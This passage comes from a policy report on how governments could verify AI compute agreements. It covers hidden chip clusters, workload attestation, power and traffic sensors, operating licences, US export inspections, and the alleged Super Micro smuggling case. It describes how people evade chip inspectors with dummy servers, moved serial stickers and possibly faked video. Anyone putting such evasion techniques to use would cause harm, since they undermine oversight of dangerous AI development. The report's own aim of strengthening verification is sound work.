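Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, because a million H100s in one place would need about a gigawatt of power. But if a tenth of the missing chips were in one secret cluster and each matched an H100, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month.

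Knowing who owns a chip is still valuable, because an overseer then knows whom to ask where the chip is and who is renting it. Ownership alone does not show either, and for most of the world's frontier chips, the owner would have to supply that information.

### Why small hidden sites are the hardest problem

Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory and study how governments could enforce an international agreement on AI. They assume that such an agreement would put all sufficiently large groups of AI chips under monitoring, and they divide the task into three problems:

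- **Acquisition.** Someone has to follow new chips from the factory and make sure that they go only to monitored sites.
- **Hidden capacity.** Someone has to find the existing chips that owners have not declared.
- **Escape.** Inspectors have to prevent a monitored site from breaking the rules, for example by training a forbidden model.

Export controls deal mainly with acquisition, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider manageable because the supply chain is so concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. If governments could not track new chips, they could stop production as a last resort. To prevent escape, inspectors would monitor each chip individually, and could cut a site's power if they could not verify its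 work.

The number of chips a violator needs matters little to either method, but it affects how hard hidden chips are to find, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of three sizes, with training times calculated for 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
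|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 29 days |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also found on hospitals and supermarkets | 10 months |
| 100 | about 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. A cooling tower on a building of that size is suspicious, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. This clue is not available for sites with only 1,000 chips.

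Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough for an inspector to work through. But between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and a site near that size could hide among the electricity use of millions of other businesses in the United States alone. An owner can also avoid the utility's records altogether by generating power on site.

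How much a hidden site matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit on training compute. A site with 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, so it poses little threat to a limit at that level, but it could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. In Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, the four proposed agreements that specify a ban on large training runs set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. As developers find more efficient algorithms, they need less compute for a given capability, so governments may have to lower their limits to levels that violators could reach at sites nobody can reliably find.

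The figure of 10,000 chips is uncertain because it relies heavily on a single open analysis. In that analysis, a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, but four misses are too few to establish a firm limit. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the analysis did not include owners who were trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with deliberate concealment, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

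Their ranking of the three problems also considers only technical difficulty. It leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. An engineer can easily cut the power to a monitored site, but the government that owns the site may refuse to allow it. Escape could therefore become the harder problem in practice, even while every hidden site was still large enough to find.

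The argument best supports starting to keep records early. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Each year of unrecorded shipments makes that search larger. The monthly reports will shorten the search for five countries, but they don't cover chips installed in the United States.

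## Checking what the chips compute

Suppose an overseer has found 50,000 H100s in a data centre in Johor and knows who owns them and who rents them. Over 90 days, the chips can supply 108 million chip-hours. The operator could use them to answer customers' questions with a finished model, to run small experiments, or to train a new and more dangerous model. The location, owner and number of chips would be the same in each case, so the overseer could not tell from these facts how the chips were being used.

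At 16 bits and 40 per cent utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP training run takes about 70 million H100-hours. Suppose an operator has used 108 million H100-hours. It declares 60 million for serving customers and 30 million for experiments, and cannot explain the other 18 million. The unexplained hours alone are too few for a run of that size, but they would be enough when combined with 52 million falsely declared serving hours. Even the 18 million unexplained hours would allow about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the European threshold.

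### What an overseer would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as the operator described it?
- Did that work comply with the rules, for example by passing required tests?
- Did the known chips do anything else on a large scale?
- Are there large clusters that nobody declared?

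The fourth is the search for hidden capacity, while the other three are about chips the overseer has already found. To show that no run exceeded a threshold, the overseer needs good answers to both the first and the third. A violator will look for the weakest check, so the system is only about as reliable as that check.

An overseer must confirm that the model a company released is the one it tested, and the test must be informative. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so overseers may learn little about a model's danger even from a genuine test result.

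Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough to answer all four questions. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence gathering, need little new technology. The study covers only jobs that occupy thousands of chips for months, because checking smaller ones would be more intrusive and require more precision.

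### Inspecting records

Operators already keep many of the necessary records. According to Ansari, cloud providers log chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power use for billing and fraud detection. Scher and Thiergart want a fuller registry for training runs, with the code, data, settings and periodic copies of the weights, so that someone else could repeat the training.

The weakness of these records is that the operator writes them. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on compute figures reported by the companies themselves, with no independent technical check. When a developer owns its chips, there isn't even a customer's bill to check its records against.

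Inspectors could read the code running on the chips without any new technology. But they would see some of the developer's most valuable secrets, and might struggle to confirm that the code they were shown was the code in use. Scher and Thiergart see a general trade-off in which inspectors with more access depend less on immature technology.

### Re-running samples of declared work

An inspector can test a declaration by repeating a small part of the declared computation. For a training run, the inspector picks a segment at random, loads the weights saved at its start, and runs the same code on the same data. The resulting weights should match those saved at the end of the segment, apart from small numerical differences. The same method can check a sample of a finished model's answers to customers.

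If 5 per cent of a run's segments were false and every false one failed the test, checking 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the run were saved in 10,000 equal segments, those 60 would be 0.6 per cent of the work. Repeating them for a 10^26 FLOP run would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 18 days.

Those H100s would have to be in a place that both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters where the overseer supplies and guards the machines, while the developer controls what information leaves. The overseer might learn only whether a sample passed. The researchers list such clusters among the things that still need to be built.

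Researchers have published protocols for checking computations by re-running them, beginning with proof-of-learning. Ansari reports that current versions have not been proven secure and that no practical system yet works at the scale of frontier training. A developer may be able to forge records of work it never did, so an inspector would also need to test for forgeries.

A successful re-run also does not settle the third question. The Johor operator's answers to customers might be genuine but have taken far fewer than 60 million hours. An inspector can time the samples, but chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart describe a developer that declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The inspector would have to work out whether the difference came from ordinary repetition or another job.

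### Measuring power and network traffic

Sensors outside the chips could help account for the missing hours. An inspector would compare the chips' power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals with what the declared work should produce. If the chips used more power than expected, or the work seemed unusually slow, the operator would have to explain why.

Ansari cites programs that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power and network use. But the operators were cooperating, and nobody had systematically tested the programs against attempts to disguise training. Nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone, either.

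False alarms matter because violations should be rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs declared as serving customers are really training runs, and a program classifies each kind correctly 95 per cent of the time. It would flag nine or ten of the violations and about 50 legitimate jobs.

Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors would watch the operator run an approved job and record its pattern of power use and traffic. They would need to see the code again only if the pattern changed.

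*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes a more basic limit of power readings. The inspector sees the total draw, but the operator controls settings that affect how much electricity each operation uses, so even a perfect meter cannot confirm that the declared work took place. Confirming that requires re-running the work or some form of cryptographic proof.

Researchers have started to study computing work disguised as something else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of recordings from Nvidia H200s that includes training hidden within work declared as serving. An inspector's sensor could also collect trade secrets if its measurements are detailed enough. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) cites research on working out a model's design from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions.

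*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network gateway that records a timestamped cryptographic fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a cluster. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched this traffic. The gateway is still a schematic design, and it would not show whether the declared work was allowed. Devices that intercept all traffic between individual chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues say these devices would require changes to advanced hardware next to the chips.

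An overseer could also limit the traffic between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. This setup could serve a text model, but the slow links would be too slow for the large updates that chips exchange in ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. But the limits might hinder lawful work with images and video, and developers are getting better at training over slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

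Export officials have considered something similar. The draft rule that BIS withdrew in March 2026 offered a licence exemption for small installations, as The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reported. The exporter would have had to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have had to use software that prevented these lawfully purchased chips from joining a larger cluster.

### Attestation of workloads

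In a location check, a chip signs a random number with its secret key. In a workload check, it would sign a certificate identifying the code, data and model used in a job. The workload check would rely on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and confidential computing, which keeps code and data secret while confirming that an agreed program ran.

Parts of this already work. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source tool that produces limited certificates, and a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined. With further development, certificates could show that a released model is the one that passed its tests.

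Certifying a frontier training run would be much harder. According to Ansari, confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, while frontier runs use hundreds or thousands. Every job would also need a certificate, or the operator could withhold certificates for the incriminating jobs.

The chips would also have to resist tampering by their owners. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Companies can fix some flaws with new firmware, but others are permanent, and eliminating them would mean replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

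An alternative is to put a simpler, more secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone breaks in. Its designers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could count operations, compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or restrict which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

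### Operating licences and Foster's plan

A renewable operating licence would let an overseer stop a chip as well as monitor it. The chip would need a signed licence, valid for a fixed time or amount of computation, to keep working normally. A safety overseer couldn't tell from the licence what the chip computes, and so would have to base each renewal on evidence from the other methods.

In one scheme Ansari describes, a GPU whose licence has expired runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. That would severely limit most owners, but 100,000 H100s would still have the power of 1,000 and could reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten months. Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which can halt part of its logic. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but nobody had manufactured the security-block design or FlexHEG,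 or tested either against physical attack.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, wants a law requiring operating licences for advanced chips. In November 2026 the news site Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that he would introduce a bill in 2027 requiring each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act would help officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it.

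Foster also said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the act's location requirements, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this. The reported assurance covered location checks, which are much simpler than a licence that must withstand attacks by a chip's owner.

Infobae's report on Foster's plan mentions no condition on what a licensed chip may compute. Such a licence could stop a smuggler, but an approved company could still train a dangerous model. Lawmakers could add safety conditions later, but foreign buyers would have good reason to worry, because whoever controls licence renewals could shut down their data centres. Some designers would therefore require several governments to approve certain decisions, but Ansari found no detailed plan for how this would work.

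### How ready the methods are

The table compares the three studies. Scher and Thiergart rate how feasible each method is and estimate how long it would take to develop.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari | Main obstacle in Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chip use | High; under 1 year | Deployable now for cloud records | Operators' declarations need independent checks |
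| Re-running samples | Medium; 1–5 years | Needs research | Detecting forged work |
| Power and traffic patterns | High; under 2 years | Deployable now with cooperative operators | Predicting what declared work should look like |
| Workload attestation | Medium; 2–5 years, using FlexHEG | Needs research | Insecure chips and untrusted suppliers |
| Operating licences | Medium; 2–5 years, using FlexHEG | Needs research | Preventing tampering |

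The studies disagree partly because they assume different opponents. Scher and Thiergart assume a state that might spend billions of dollars on evasion. They estimated two to four years for timed location checks because the chip's key would have to be safe from such a state. Ansari assesses cooperative and hostile settings separately. Baker and colleagues consider simple classification by power use too coarse to answer any of their four questions fully, and want a detailed comparison with the declared work.

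Scher and Thiergart differ more from Ansari on network limits. They thought these limits could be ready within a year using existing equipment. Ansari considers external limits near-term and limits built into chips speculative, and cites doubts about how long either would remain useful. Ansari also cites an estimate that counters and similar mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be present in enough chips.

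Scher and Thiergart published their estimates in November 2024, so the shortest estimated times have passed. Two years later, researchers were still publishing designs and laboratory measurements for several of these methods. The estimates make more sense if measured from when someone commits the money and staff.

### What location checks would already supply

A government that had introduced location checks would already have some of the tools for checking what chips compute. The chips' keys could sign workload certificates, and the system for distributing firmware could deliver monitoring software. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that chips already transmit detailed data on their temperature and power use.

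A registry may be the most valuable part. Without it, the overseer in Johor wouldn't know that there were 108 million chip-hours to explain.

Landmark servers would contribute less. They might help deliver licences, but they couldn't repeat a training run or test a model. An overseer would still need saved training records, trusted clusters, sensors, better protection for the keys, and a legal right to demand all this from operators.

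The Chip Security Act might not produce even the technical parts, because companies could comply through audits or written statements instead.

### Whether compute thresholds will keep their value

All these methods are more practical if an overseer can ignore jobs below a compute threshold. Critics argue that any fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in about four. By then, a 90-day training run would need about 325 H100s, down from about 32,500 today.

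Developers can also make a model more capable without a large new training run. They can let it compute for longer before answering, or train a smaller model to imitate it. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to a study that Ansari cites. Regulators could lower the threshold to catch more of this work, but this would also catch many harmless academic and commercial projects.

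Baker and colleagues accept that limiting compute probably cannot keep a capability out of reach indefinitely. They want verification to cover the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities become cheap. They think frontier development still needed thousands of chips after reasoning models arrived, and after the release of R1, an efficient model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production, though at a high cost.

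To account for the growth in running models, the proposed definition of large-scale use covers any job that occupies thousands of chips for months, whether it trains a model or runs one. This would close much of the gap left by a threshold for single training runs, but a small group running a copied model would still fall outside the definition.

The reply is persuasive for new capabilities that first appear in very large projects, but much weaker once a dangerous capability takes little computing power to develop. Scher and Thiergart use the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger because the field cannot yet define dangerous development well enough to check for it directly, and they expect the stand-in to become inadequate. An overseer could still use a size threshold to decide whom to inspect, then test their models to decide what to do next.

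Lower thresholds would also require more accurate measurements. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 5 per cent error leaves the equivalent of 5,000 chips unaccounted for. Those chips would take about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only two months to reach 10^25 and six days to reach 10^24.

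## Inspecting sites and staffing the checks

Sensors, trusted clusters and saved training records are useful only if someone visits the data centre to install, guard or examine them. BIS already sends inspectors abroad to check exported goods. A safety regime built on export enforcement would probably inherit these inspectors, along with their records and habits, so it matters how well they do their current job.

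### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of all the AI compute in the country. Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. For the first, researchers added up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged had been diverted from lawful supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this figure to account for false allegations and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the chips each might sell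 in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves, which gave about 700,000.

Epoch AI's detection rate is mostly a guess, informed by tax evasion and corporate fraud. It ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, and with the other inputs unchanged, the lowest rate implies eight times as much smuggling as the highest. Two unproven cases, involving customers of Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total.

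Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). Its researchers had found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. A ChinaTalk analyst later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates are not independent, because both later ones drew on CNAS's work.

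Customs records provide some separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but so might different ways of recording goods that pass through a port.

Proven cases of AI chip diversion are a poor guide to the total, since they depend on how hard anyone has looked. Most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list have not been tested in court, and one that ended in a plea deal concerned just 1,776 H100s. The claim that little diversion has been proved is easier to defend than the broader one made in 2025 by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer, which reported his remark, cited contrary evidence, including fraud charges in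 Singapore that were reportedly linked to chip smuggling.

Even Epoch AI's lower figure of 290,000 H100s would be enough to worry a safety overseer, because that many chips in one cluster could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about ten days.

### The inspectors BIS has

BIS calls its visits to foreign buyers end-use checks. A specialist picks a shipment that looks risky, and an export control officer usually goes to see whether the goods are there and in proper use. The result is favourable, unfavourable or, if the officer could not complete the check, unverified. Some checks take place before BIS grants a licence, and others, called post-shipment verifications, after delivery.

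Officers prioritized 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that 99 were still open in the bureau's records and that 23 of these had never taken place. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, the bureau had failed to put Chinese companies with bad results on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the bureau's case system cannot send reminders and supervisors had to look up each check by hand.

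The same audit counted 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong in those five years, or one verification for about every 14,600 shipments. Most shipments presumably didn't need a visit, so this low rate is less serious than the missed follow-up, which involved shipments that BIS had already decided deserved attention.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which concerns Russia and Belarus, found similar weaknesses in how BIS chooses what to check. Specialists used spreadsheets to search millions of shipping records. One looked back 12 months and another five years, and none prepared a risk assessment. BIS had closed seven of the 290 cases opened in the period under review, because a case generally takes four to five years.

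Grunewald reports in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that BIS conducts about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide and has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Malaysia has 55 data centres in operation. If each visit took two working days, including travel and paperwork, visiting all of them once would take that officer more than five months, leaving no time during that period for checks in Singapore, Thailand or elsewhere in the region, or for checks on other kinds of goods.

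The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would fully make up for the agency's small budget and outdated technology, even if Congress granted all of it. They therefore favour methods that companies can carry out and BIS can supervise.

### The replica servers

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men linked to Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia chips. The case is the most detailed public account of how someone might try to fool a chip inspector. The charges are allegations, and the men are presumed innocent.

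According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, three men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went there over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

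Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the size of the buyer's purchases, put holds on shipments and began audits. According to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that two of the men worked to get the holds lifted. One allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it seem the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators filled storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, which looked like Super Micro's products but did not work.

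The Commerce Department sent its own inspectors in December 2025. Before they arrived, one defendant and a broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies and used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so that they could move them. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say in its announcement whether the inspectors believed what they saw.

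Supermicro (2026) stressed that it is not a defendant and announced that it had put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with the third man, a contractor. Its chief executive later said that the men had deceived the company too.

BIS had reason to expect smugglers to copy serial numbers onto other servers when they had notice of an inspection. The Information reported in December 2024 that smugglers were doing this, and Gregory Allen cited the report in written testimony to a House committee. BIS commonly gives notice because its staff schedule visits through embassies, foreign governments and sometimes the companies themselves.

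Several simple checks would probably have exposed the replicas:

- **Switch the servers on.** The inspector should choose them at random and have a chip in each sign a fresh number with its secret key. A dummy cannot do this, and a real server borrowed for the day would have the wrong key if BIS kept a registry.
- **Examine the labels.** Heat and glue leave marks, and a sticker on a box is weak evidence of what is inside it.
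- **Check who is in the room.** The company should name its representatives in advance, so that the inspector can compare their credentials with the list.
- **Ask where the servers will run.** Epoch AI estimates that the purchases contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. At Nvidia's rated power the chips alone would need nearly 70 megawatts, and a landlord or electricity company could quickly confirm whether the buyer had access to that much.

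Avellar and Grunewald recommend the first three in some form, though they would make the signed reply, a stronger test, optional because it takes time. The Super Micro allegations suggest that the signed reply should be routine for large orders. According to Bloomberg's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the indictment also gave the Chip Security Act new urgency a week before the House committee voted on it.

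### Ten methods compared

Avellar and Grunewald compared ten ways of checking exported chips. They took ideas from nuclear inspections, banking and AI governance research, and also considered new ones. They kept those that could be running in about a year at an acceptable cost and had a reasonable chance of detecting or deterring violations.

A method rated "high" for effectiveness is hard to evade even for buyers with state backing. A sophisticated opponent could get round a method rated "medium", and a moderately well-funded opponent could defeat a "low" method on its own. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test them.

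| Method | What the checker does | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Traces a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Visits the site and compares chips with records | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Watches through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
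| Directed video walkthrough | Tells staff with a camera where to go and what to open | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Has the owner send in chosen chips at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location check | Times a chip's signed reply | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer check | Looks for hidden owners and links to restricted companies | Medium | Not invasive |
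| Audit of customer checks | Reviews whether the exporter did them properly | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business check | Compares the declared use with the customer's known business | Low | Not invasive |
| Compute provisioning audit | Adds up the compute a cloud provider supplied to each customer | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The high rating for on-site inspection seems generous if the inspector only reads serial numbers. Export agencies do not yet use the other two highly rated methods, so smugglers have had no chance to practise evading them.

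Video is cheaper than travel, but someone could replace the feed with an AI-generated fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors make unexpected requests, such as asking someone on site to hold up a code the auditor has just supplied. Each fixed camera could have a cryptographic identity and stand in view of another camera, which would show anyone tampering with it.

They propose using the methods in layers. Delay-based checks would run all the time, video would provide periodic confirmation, and inspectors would travel to the riskiest sites or wherever something looked wrong. This is a sensible use of a small staff. The last two methods matter most for safety oversight because only they concern what customers do with chips, but they are the weakest on the list, and neither received a high rating. A line-of-business check might catch a small biology laboratory with an unexplained supercomputer,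 but an AI company that said it was training AI would pass.

### Auditors paid by the importer

Grunewald and his colleagues at IAPS want BIS to accredit private firms to inspect chips. An importer would have to hire one of these firms as a condition of a licence or licence exemption. BIS would approve each firm's inspection plan and could penalise a firm that did not follow it. The candidates include large accounting firms and companies that already test and certify industrial goods.

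Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' price. BIS would need 6 to 14 people to run the programme.

The inspection rate amounts to 840 visits a year, so each would cost about $3,000. That seems low for a visit in which a specialist travels to the site, chooses servers and tests them. But even at ten times that price, inspections would cost $25 a year per chip, so cost is a weak objection. Staffing the inspections may be harder than funding them. The same rate applied to the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips would mean nearly 17,000 visits a year, more than eleven times the number of checks BIS now makes for all kinds of goods.

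The conflict of interest is a stronger objection. The importer would choose and pay the auditor, and an auditor who reported a missing rack could lose the contract. The Super Micro case, which allegedly involved a friendly auditor, shows how attractive a lenient one might be. Audits also depend on documents from people with something to gain. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are essentially a buyer's statements about itself, and that someone planning to divert goods will not admit it.

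A lenient auditor could follow the approved plan exactly and still avoid difficult questions, so BIS would need more than the power to penalise departures from the plan. It could assign auditors itself, pay them from a common fund financed by importers, and move them between clients every few years. It could also repeat a random 5 per cent of inspections. For a million chips, that would be 42 visits a year, which a small government team could manage, and auditors would not know in advance which of their reports BIS would check.

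### Sites that nobody declared

Inspectors can do everything right at declared sites and still miss a secret one, a lesson Avellar and Grunewald draw from Iraq. In its early years the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities. This contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began considering a country's nuclear activity as a whole, using a much broader range of information to decide what to inspect.

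The equivalent for chips is to compare what a company or country has bought with what inspectors can find. The allegations about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, came from such a comparison. A Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. An inspector who visited only those sites might have found nothing wrong.

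The missing 50,000 might have been in storage, on their way to a site, or lawfully sold by Megaspeed, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. But a gap that large gives an overseer reason to ask the company where they went, and the overseer can find it only by comparing import records with site counts.

Employees can reveal a hidden site more directly. Many people must have known about the replica servers if the allegations are true, including executives, brokers and warehouse workers. On 20 May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) sets out its terms:

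- An informant whose original information led to a fine would receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected.
- BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report.
- Employers could not dismiss, demote or threaten an employee for reporting.

A House committee approved a companion bill in April. The reward could be large in a case worth billions of dollars, though an informant might wait years for it at BIS's present speed. The bill would protect people who report suspected export violations, but not an engineer who reported that a lawful developer had ignored a dangerous test result.

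### What BIS's staff could do for safety

BIS's investigators know how to trace goods through brokers and shell companies, and they have worked with the FBI on cases that led to criminal charges. Its officers have arranged visits through embassies and foreign governments. A safety overseer would need these skills to find undeclared chips. It should also keep BIS's "unverified" rating, because it will often have evidence of neither a violation nor compliance. BIS gave that rating to 94 of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023.

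End-use checks give officers no practice in reading training code, re-running part of a computation or judging whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good, so adding more inspectors of the present kind would not be enough. BIS would have to hire engineers or borrow them from another agency, and AI companies would be competing for the same people.

Security is another weakness. *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025), from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, describes cyberattacks that government auditors staged on BIS in 2025. MeriTalk reported that BIS did not detect the attacks until the auditors set off alerts on purpose, and then failed to shut the attackers out. Shipping records are already sensitive, and training records and model weights would be more so. A developer asked to hand them over would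 have good reason to refuse until BIS could protect them, since a thief who took the weights from BIS would have a dangerous model without smuggling chips to train one.

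## Extending the rules to domestic developers

Better engineers and safer computers would not change which companies BIS can legally check. Suppose a company based in Texas trains a model there with 10^27 FLOP, using its own chips and data centre. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, this takes about 325,000 H100s running for 90 days. The site would need roughly 455 megawatts, and its capacity would be about 430 times the limit in the remote-access rule.

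### A training run in Texas

The Chip Security Act would not cover these chips because it applies only to exported ones. According to WilmerHale, both licence requirements in the remote-access rule concern chips in or going to foreign countries. One depends on whether the data centre serves companies that fail the headquarters test, and the other covers Malaysia and the four other high-risk countries, whatever the chips are used for. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to that list, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), but this power does not extend to American states.

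The 2024 cloud proposal applied only to foreign customers. The Texas company has no cloud provider, and if it rented from one, it would be exempt as an American customer.

Only the 2024 reporting proposal would have brought the run to BIS's attention. The run uses ten times the proposed threshold of 10^26 operations, and the cluster's 16-bit peak, about 3.2 × 10^20 operations a second, is more than three times the hardware threshold. The company would have had to report its plans up to six months before training began.

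The table shows what BIS would learn from each tool, and how that would change if a Japanese company rented the Texas site or the Texas company built in Malaysia instead.

| Tool | Texas company in Texas | Japanese company renting in Texas | Texas company using its own chips in Johor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act (pending) | Nothing | Nothing | The chips' location, or periodic statements accounting for them |
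| Remote-access rule (in force) | Nothing | Nothing | Monthly reports of new shipments |
| 2024 cloud proposal | Nothing | The customer and the run, if the model might help hackers | Nothing |
| 2024 reporting proposal | The run and the cluster | The cluster, from its owner | The run and the cluster |

Of the four, only the remote-access rule is in force, and it has already affected the companies it targets. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia B300s. The rule would not require the Texas company to file anything.

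### The intrusion at Hugging Face

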